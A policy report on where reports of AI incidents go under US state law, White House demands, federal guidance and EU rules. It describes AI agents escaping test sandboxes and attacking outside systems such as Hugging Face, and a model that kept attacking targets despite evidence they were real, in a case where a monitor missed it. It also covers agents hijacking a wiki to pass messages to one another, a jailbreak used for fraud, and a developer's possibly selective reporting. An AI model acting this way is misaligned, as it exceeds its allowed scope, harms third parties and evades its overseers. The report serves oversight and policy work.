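Two kinds of harm need something other than a threshold. The first is harm too dangerous to wait for a score. Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or if a developer lost control of its system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that even a single case of smallpox must be reported. The second is continuous harm with no clear start or end, such as a steady level of psychological distress among users of a popular chatbot. For this they suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses rise too far above it. Developers would all have to count the same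 thing, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently use overlapping but different measures.

Whether repeated failures count as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. For example, the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted could be one incident with a single cause or 20 separate incidents. The answer affects any measure of spread.

The US guidance leaves most of this to the companies. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to establish their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, companies may rate the severity of similar incidents differently.

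### Patterns that no single company can see

Some incidents look minor until someone compares them with others. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, funded influence campaigns that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles and spread them through sites that impersonated real news outlets. Gomez and Machado report that such state-run campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and independent media auditors identified the Russian campaigns. Gomez and colleagues say that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed them.

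This is a good reason to let security agencies see some reports that look like routine fraud or misinformation. The same argument supports sending some reports to consumer or health regulators. If users of four different chatbots are becoming delusional in similar ways, each company sees only its own users, and an intelligence service has no particular reason to look. A regulator that received reports from all four companies would be much better placed to notice the pattern.

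Companies also miss incidents in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that developers may be unable to detect diffuse harms, so these become known only if the people affected report them.

### Foreign states, infrastructure and dangerous details

Critical infrastructure and foreign state involvement often appear together as grounds for involving a security agency, but the first can be established much sooner. A water company knows immediately that an intrusion into its systems affects critical infrastructure, but it may take months to learn whether the intruder worked for a foreign government, a criminal gang or nobody.

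For this reason Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria, calling it "rarely determinable at triage". International health rules set a precedent, since they apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The framework also leaves out the affected sector, because a severe incident needs the same international response in any sector. That reasoning applies less well to a national official, who needs to know whether the victim was a hospital or a bank to find the right regulator.

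The risk of helping an attacker is mainly a reason to limit who sees the details of an incident, and has little bearing on who should act on them. It is dangerous to publish an unpatched flaw in a government website or the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards, but usually not the fact that customers lost money. Once the website's owner has fixed the flaw, much of the reason for secrecy is gone, although a method that works on other sites may stay sensitive for longer.

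### Four cases sorted

The table shows how the criteria apply to two real cases from 2026 and two hypothetical ones. In the third case, a fraudster gets a model to write convincing scam messages by using a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses the model's safety rules. In the fourth, a user of a companion chatbot dies by suicide after months of conversations with it.

| Criterion | Visa applications | False police tip | Jailbreak used for fraud | Death after chatbot conversations |
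|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Source | Source | Target, then tool | Possible source |
| Who directed it | Nobody; the task was to use a practice form | Unclear; the model was told to invent tasks | The fraudster | No attacker; the chatbot may have worked as designed |
| Who suffered | State Department | Police; potentially a suspect or the victim's family | People who received the messages | A customer and the family |
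| Kind of harm | False entries in a government system | False information about a murder | Financial loss | Psychological harm and death |
| Severity and spread | Very low; 20 forms | Very low; could have been serious | Often modest per victim, perhaps large in total | Extreme for one family; spread unknown |
| Foreign state or infrastructure | No foreign state; federal website | No foreign state; local police website | Unknown at first | No |
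| Would details help an attacker? | Perhaps, if the website has weak checks | Slightly | Yes, the jailbreak itself | Rarely |
| Likely route | Security channel and the department | The police force; perhaps the security channel | Both channels | Consumer protection channel |

In the visa case, the model's conduct and the outcome suggest different priorities. Hoefer considers the case much like a control incident, since the model left its practice environment. But nobody processed the forms, so a harm-based scale would rate the incident near zero. An agency that studies how AI agents escape their limits should therefore want the report, even though one that ranks reports by damage would reasonably give it the lowest priority.

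The jailbreak belongs in both of Raunak and Cihon's proposed groups, because the fraudster attacked the model and then used it to commit a crime. It is not a control incident, because an adversary directed the model. It might be a cybersecurity incident even though nobody broke into a computer, since the federal definition includes violations of acceptable use policies and AI companies typically prohibit fraud in theirs. The people who lost money would see it simply as a consumer matter. The security agency needs the jailbreak text and has reason to keep it quiet, while the consumer agency needs a description of the scam messages and has reason to publish it.

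Almost every row for the chatbot death points to the consumer protection channel, but the case could still be overlooked there. A single death is far from the top of a scale that ends in millions. The cause will also be disputed, and Gomez and colleagues found that they couldn't tell from individual interactions whether such harm would have happened without the AI. The death might arguably count as a control incident if the chatbot had broken its developer's rules on self-harm. However, the US guidance is mainly for organizations that give highly capable agents long tasks with little supervision, which is very different from offering a companion chatbot.

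### Why early facts mislead

The Hugging Face break-in changed category as people learned more about it. According to the timeline that OpenAI presented at a security conference, its agents overloaded an internal server for software packages on July 4 and caused an outage (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials and patched the flaw that the agents had exploited, much as a company would after any security fault. On July 20, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, reported that Hugging Face had confirmed a cyberattack powered by an AI agent. SC Media UK then identified the attacker as OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing sandbox (*Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*).

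According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have its credentials there revoked, and learned that they already had been because the intruders had used them. Until then, OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not that they had attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, so neither company could have filed an accurate report of a control incident. An official who read only Hugging Face's side could reasonably have suspected criminals or a foreign intelligence service.

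A developer can also be wrong about its own model's behavior. On July 30, Anthropic described three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. It says it relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs, and that its wish to disclose quickly limited the first analysis.

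If a form had asked for the cause in July, the answer would have been a misconfigured test, which would suggest sending the incident to an IT department. By September, the answer would have been a model willing to attack systems despite considerable evidence that they were real, which is a matter for whoever oversees dangerous AI. Automated triage might not have caught the mistake. Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the Mythos 5 case and found that it would not have raised an alarm, because it treated the targets as simulated, as the model had argued.

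Incidents should still be reported promptly, because a victim can be warned before anyone has established intent or attribution. Establishing those takes longer because the evidence is spread across several companies' logs and sometimes a government's secret files. A security agency that accepts reports only after someone has identified a hostile state will therefore receive many of its most important reports late.

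Sometimes the facts needed to route an incident are never established. In one case that Gomez and colleagues tested, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so a rule that relied on the developer to report would have produced no report.

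## Where do US rules send reports from AI developers?

No US federal law clearly requires an AI developer to report a break-in like those of 2026, as Fischer and Presta noted at the end of November. The states impose the binding duties, which cover only extreme events. The White House has demanded much more than the states, but has not named a penalty for refusing. Three federal agencies have also published voluntary reporting practices. The states, the White House and the agencies disagree on what developers should report and to whom.

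### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

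1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

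A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a market dip like the one that followed the fake Pentagon image would not qualify on that ground, even if it were much larger.

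The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the statute on CounselStack, a legal research site. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office only has to review reports from developers.

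If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline shortens to 24 hours. The developer must then tell "an authority" that is appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and it is up to the developer to decide which one.

This emergency duty applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require harm to have already happened. If an AI agent took over a hospital's medication system but had not yet hurt anyone, the danger would be imminent, but the 24-hour duty would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the remaining category describes.

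California's Office of Emergency Services is neither a consumer protection authority nor a national security one. It is a natural recipient for reports of disasters, but probably less so for reports that a model has been deceiving its engineers. The office and the state attorney general can forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other appropriate state agencies, so a report could reach a federal security agency or a state consumer regulator. Neither the office nor the attorney general has to forward reports, and before doing so they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the reporting section does not require anyone to notify the victim.

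SB 53 also creates two less direct channels. Large developers must send the Office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries describe risks rather than events, but all five of the 2026 cases began during internal use. Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected from retaliation if they take certain concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. The legislature removed contractors from this protection during negotiations over the bill, so staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular would have to rely on other laws.

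### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold

What OpenAI's agents did in July was close to what SB 53 describes. They carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered and escaped OpenAI's test environment. But there were no reported deaths or injuries, or losses anywhere near $1 billion, which rules out the law's categories for stolen weights, materialized catastrophic risk and loss of control.

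The deception category is harder to rule out, because it does not require harm. The exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and was not designed to make the agents deceive the company. But for the category to cover this case, someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely exploited a flaw in its systems, and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has "clearly met" the standard, which leaves some room to argue that this one did.

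The threshold is high partly because of concessions to the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the result "very light-touch". The amendments it lists include limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold, because developers and researchers were looking into tens of thousands of questionable model actions in September, and an emergency agency could not usefully read a report on each one. But California's threshold is very high. If a developer loses control of a model without any deception, it does not have to report it to the state until someone is hurt, when the best opportunity to prevent the injury has passed. A duty to report only escapes that reached an outside system would have covered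 all the break-ins described earlier without requiring a report on every contained failure.

Even a lower threshold would have done little for Services Australia, because a report under SB 53 would have gone to California. The agency would have heard about the Medicare breach only if OpenAI or a California official had chosen to tell it. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify the agency after documenting the breach, so it would have missed a 15-day deadline had one applied.

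### New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares them with California's law and finds that all three have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their main elements. The clearest difference for incident reports is the deadline. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, while California ordinarily allows 15 days but only 24 hours in cases of imminent danger.

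According to Fischer and Presta, the two new laws define a critical safety incident essentially as California does, so they will probably not produce reports of events like those of 2026. They will, however, make developers report disasters sooner. A company operating in all three states will presumably plan around the 72-hour limit.

A report filed early can be inaccurate because the facts are still changing. A report filed three days after OpenAI's agents caused the July 4 outage, for example, would probably have described only an internal fault. This is a good reason to let developers amend their reports rather than delay them, because an early report can prompt another organization to check its own systems.

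### How a federal rule could replace the state report

A clause in SB 53 could redirect reports from California to the federal government. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares to the Office that it will use the alternative must then meet the federal standard, and it violates California law if it doesn't.

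The federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so a developer could satisfy SB 53 by reporting only to a federal agency. If that agency dealt mainly with national security, reports that would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services would go to a security agency instead, without any change to the statute. The clause would spare companies from filing the same report twice. However, the state attorney general would no longer automatically have a report to pass on, and the Office might have fewer cases for the anonymized annual summary due from 2027.

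Including guidance documents is unusual because federal guidance is often voluntary. If California designated a voluntary document, that document would become binding on any developer that chose to follow it. This matters because the federal government has so far produced detailed guidance on AI incidents but no statute.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced a White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the Force issued its first demand, that AI companies disclose and remedy incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Aydogan reports that the Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but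 did not specify penalties or means of enforcement.

The Force's leaders then warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

It is unclear how far the demand is mandatory. Seven weeks after the Force's statement, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required such reports. Stan adds that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Prosecution is not an obvious threat either, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. That is hard to prove when a model acted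 on its own.

The government may have enough practical influence to make up for this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring government approval before the release of an advanced model would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A company that expects to need the White House's goodwill for its next release has a strong incentive to report, even if its lawyers doubt the Force's authority. But that incentive is to report to the White House, because a consumer agency or a foreign victim has no comparable influence over the company.

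One of the Force's four leaders is a consumer protection official, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In principle, his position could give the FTC early notice of an incident that affects consumers. The Force's chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. The other two leaders are Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

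The assignments so far favor the security side. According to Stan, Michael will build the reporting system, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the White House's accord with AI companies. The Force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and model control and accountability. Harm to chatbot users might fall under accountability, but it is not listed separately.

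The visa case is a weak example of a national security emergency, since the applications came to nothing. But it involved a government website and showed that a model could leave a practice environment and act on a real public service, so it is reasonable for the government to want to know about it. However, a reporting duty based entirely on national security gives a company little guidance on an incident that harms only its own customers.

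### Emil Michael's unfinished reporting process

The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. Michael's system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It covers attacks on AI systems, criminals' misuse of them, and actions that AI agents take without instructions.

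There has been little visible progress since then. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), the Force discussed a related idea in mid-November, which was to have critical sectors report cyberattacks that use AI. Those reports would come from the organizations attacked, such as power companies, rather than from the AI developer. That would make them closer to the reports envisaged by CIRCIA, a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure operators. At the time of the discussion, the US law that underpins the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire in a month.

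By early December there was still no public sign that Michael's process was finished. NIST was also at an early stage. In a November 2 bulletin, it still listed sharing incident information as future work.

The White House currently expects companies to report immediately but has not published a procedure. The closest thing to a precedent is Anthropic's approach in October, when it told the affected agencies and briefed the White House. That may work for a company whose executives can call senior officials, but a smaller developer might not know whom to contact. Even OpenAI's notice in the Medicare case, which reached the right department, sat unread for a day and a half in an inbox for public tips.

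A workable process would need at least a contact that someone monitors day and night, and a definition of what to report. The word "jailbreak" could cover anything from getting a chatbot to swear to extracting instructions for making a weapon. Without a threshold, Michael's office could receive far more reports than it can read, or very few if companies decide that most events are too minor to report.

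### Victims, government and public in the voluntary practices

The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their joint guidance on control incidents. It consists of ten practices in five stages, and the last three form a stage called "Report":

- **Practice 8:** coordinate with affected parties.
- **Practice 9:** notify government.
- **Practice 10:** share information publicly.

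Practice 8 of the NIST, NSA and CISA guidance treats contacting victims as a separate task, so a company cannot assume that telling a government agency is enough. SB 53 has no equivalent. Putting victims first also makes practical sense because they may have a server to repair, although the practices are not necessarily numbered in the order they should be carried out. Much of this work starts before any incident. The agencies want operators to set up channels in advance so that outsiders can report control incidents and affected third parties can supply information. Such a channel could have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew only part of what had happened.

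Hoefer describes channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with the three government agencies that wrote the guidance: NIST, the NSA and CISA. None of them is a consumer protection body. They would probably use the same report differently. NIST could look for weaknesses that better standards might prevent, CISA could warn other potential victims, and the NSA could compare the event with what it knows about foreign hackers.

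NIST is the least like a security agency of the three because it develops technical standards and does not regulate companies, so a developer might be more candid with it. But the NIST center that helped write the guidance may be less independent than it appears. An Associated Press investigation, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. A company might reasonably worry that an embarrassing near-miss it shares with the center's engineers will be passed on to others.

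The guidance differs most from state law on near-misses. If a test environment nearly fails but holds, California doesn't require the developer to report it, but the guidance gives the developer a way to tell the government. Hoefer argues that collecting such reports could show which safeguards fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviors seldom lead to harm. One company's logs would be too small a sample for some of these questions.

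A company following the guidance would also have to produce much more than California's four-part form requires. Hoefer lists preserved evidence, a reconstruction of what the agents did, tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. These would give investigators a far better record, but they would be equally useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company. A developer that follows the guidance in full therefore takes a legal risk that a less careful competitor can avoid, without penalty, by saying nothing.

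Companies can report only what they notice. Chris Painter, president of METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, told Congress that frontier companies now leave the supervision of models under test almost entirely to other AI systems because there is too much data for researchers to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The federal agencies' guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. This advice may do more to shorten delays than a reporting deadline would, since most of the delay over the false police tip came before Anthropic had detected it.

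NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" all organizations that use AI to adopt the practices. The agency considers the practices particularly important for those who defend national security systems at the Department of War and its contractors. That emphasis suggests that security staff, who already have contacts in the security channel, are the most likely to hear about the guidance.

### What the Accord and the bills in Congress would change

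The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed on September 29, deals mainly with what happens inside companies. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is nonbinding, although Trump has called it "morally binding". On December 3, Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor.

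Outside auditors could affect incident reporting even without a new duty to report. An auditor who examines old test runs might find a break-in that the company's monitors missed, as OpenAI did when it reviewed its own runs after the Hugging Face breach. An auditor could also question a decision to treat an escape as a minor fault. How much this helps anyone outside the company depends on what auditors may disclose and to whom. If they report only to the company that pays them, the government and the victim will still have to wait for the company to tell them.

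Congress could create the federal duty that is now missing. Hashim and colleagues identify three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The differences matter for incident reports:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan in its revised form, is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version introduced in July, which would have set national standards for incident reporting as well as for audits and assessments of catastrophic risk.
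- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A regulator with that power could take a developer's past incidents into account when deciding on its next model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

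The SAFE AI Act would change the incentives most. An evaluator working inside the company might learn of an incident without waiting for a formal report, and a victim such as Hugging Face would have a clearer claim for compensation. However, a prompt and frank notice to the victim could become evidence against the developer in a liability claim, so the draft would need to reward early disclosure, or at least penalize concealment heavily enough to outweigh that risk. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

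A regulator in the Commerce Department could act against the model itself, which current recipients such as CISA and the Office of Emergency Services are not set up to do. It also would not be an intelligence or defense body. But the bills focus on frontier models and dangerous capabilities, so the regulator might have little interest in widespread but undramatic harm to consumers.

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Even if one passes, developers could still owe reports to California, New York and Illinois. California could accept the federal report instead under its equivalence clause if the federal standard was at least as strict as its own.

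## Where do the EU, Britain and Australia send reports?

Unlike the US federal government, the EU has a binding law on AI incidents. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. But no single European office receives all the reports. The EU's AI Act creates two reporting routes and its cybersecurity laws create two more, and one event can trigger several of them.

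| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
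| NIS2 Directive | Operator of an essential or important service | Significant cyber incident | CSIRT or national cyber authority | 24 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours |

### High-risk systems

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or is a safety component in a regulated product. Its provider, usually the developer, must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. These authorities check that products on sale meet EU rules and can order unsafe ones off the market.

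DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

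These are close to the OECD's categories of harm, but most now include the word "serious", which the Act does not define. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticized the terms as vague.

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The 15-day limit runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a slow investigation does not extend it. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must also tell national rights bodies if the incident involved fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns a single company could not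 detect.

The early warning system is not yet working. The European Commission had expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect. Even then, it probably won't cover the death of a companion chatbot's user, because offering companionship is not in itself a high-risk use.

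### The most powerful models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already in force. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

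The Act gives no number of days, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. OpenAI has signed this voluntary code, which sets these limits for a first report:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

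Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code also addresses companies' fear that a report will look like a confession. It states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. He also finds that the Code takes account of near-misses, which the Act never mentions. A series of near-misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. The signatory does not have to file an incident report for each one, so the AI Office may learn of a pattern only after the company has recognized it.

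### Attacks and exploited flaws

The NIS2 Directive covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Operators in these sectors must report significant incidents, which are those that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to other people. The operator sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. It must also tell customers where appropriate. As the victim, the operator can report an intrusion without knowing whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

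Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has put a similar duty on makers of software and connected devices. They file through ENISA's platform, which sends each report to ENISA and a national CSIRT at the same time. The first two deadlines are the same as under NIS2, but the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available.

It is unclear whether this second law covers an AI agent that exploits a flaw without being told to. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a product called Artifactory. If that happened today, the product's maker could argue that no malicious actor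 was involved, although every other customer would be just as exposed. Reporting would be safer, and the law also allows voluntary reports.

If an agent used a flaw like this to enter a German hospital's systems and read patient records, the hospital would have to send one report to its CSIRT or cyber authority and another to a data protection authority. The software maker might have to send one to a CSIRT and ENISA, and the agent's developer might have to send one to the AI Office. These reports would all describe the same events, but on different forms.

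In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point to reduce this duplication. An organization would file one report with ENISA's system, which would pass it to the authorities entitled to it under NIS2, the EU's data protection law, DORA and some other laws. The proposal was in a companion bill to the AI amendment that took effect in July, and that bill appears not to have been adopted yet. The proposal did not cover reports under the AI Act, so the developer in the hospital example would still have to file separately.

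### The national security exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. National governments insisted on keeping control of this area, and there are good reasons not to send details of an intelligence system to a product regulator.

The exclusion means that the reporting route depends on who uses the system as much as on the harm. For example, a system for identifying suspects might flag an innocent woman. If the police were using it, it would normally be high-risk, and once the postponed rules apply, the provider might have to report the error as a breach of her rights, usually to a data protection authority. If an intelligence service were using a version built only for national security, the AI Act would not require a report.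 The service might answer to a parliamentary committee or a specialist court under national law, but the woman might never learn that AI had played a part.

The word "exclusively" narrows the gap, because a system that serves both civilian and security purposes stays within the Act. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, not models, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to both an intelligence service and the public still has its duties under Article 55. However, the service might not tell the developer about an incident.

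### The first enforcement test

OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face break-in was the first real test of the AI Office route. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it published its disclosure on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 21. Ten days later, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, the Commission heard much sooner than Services Australia later did. But without the dates of OpenAI's discovery and report, outsiders can't check whether it met the Code's five-day limit.

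The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. Its preferred first step is a "technical compliance dialogue" with the company, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). If that fails, it can demand information, evaluate a model or require changes. The enforcing unit had only 36 people, according to The Next Web, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 staff. Fortune also mentions a confidential tool for whistleblowers, through which the Office can learn of incidents that a company leaves out of its reports.

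By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, over the summer's break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents both companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. The office's questions covered security, external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

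The word "investigation" was slightly premature, because the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing them and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can fine the company up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete answers, so the October requests have legal force even if the original report was voluntary.

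OpenAI seems to have reported selectively. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a public registry of software packages that its agents targeted in May. Independent researchers had revealed the episode. OpenAI said its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had looked for security flaws there.

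Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the Commission had received a report on it. Euractiv says OpenAI never reported it. The confusion may come from a Commission briefing on September 7. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the spokesperson was discussing the wiki when he said the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, but he might have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face.

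### Did OpenAI have to report at all?

Lawyers disagree on two points, the first being whether the break-in was serious enough to meet the statute's definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the damage to Hugging Face is hard to describe as serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The Code's five-day limit for reporting such breaches also suggests that they count, and OpenAI signed the Code, but a voluntary code cannot widen a statutory definition.

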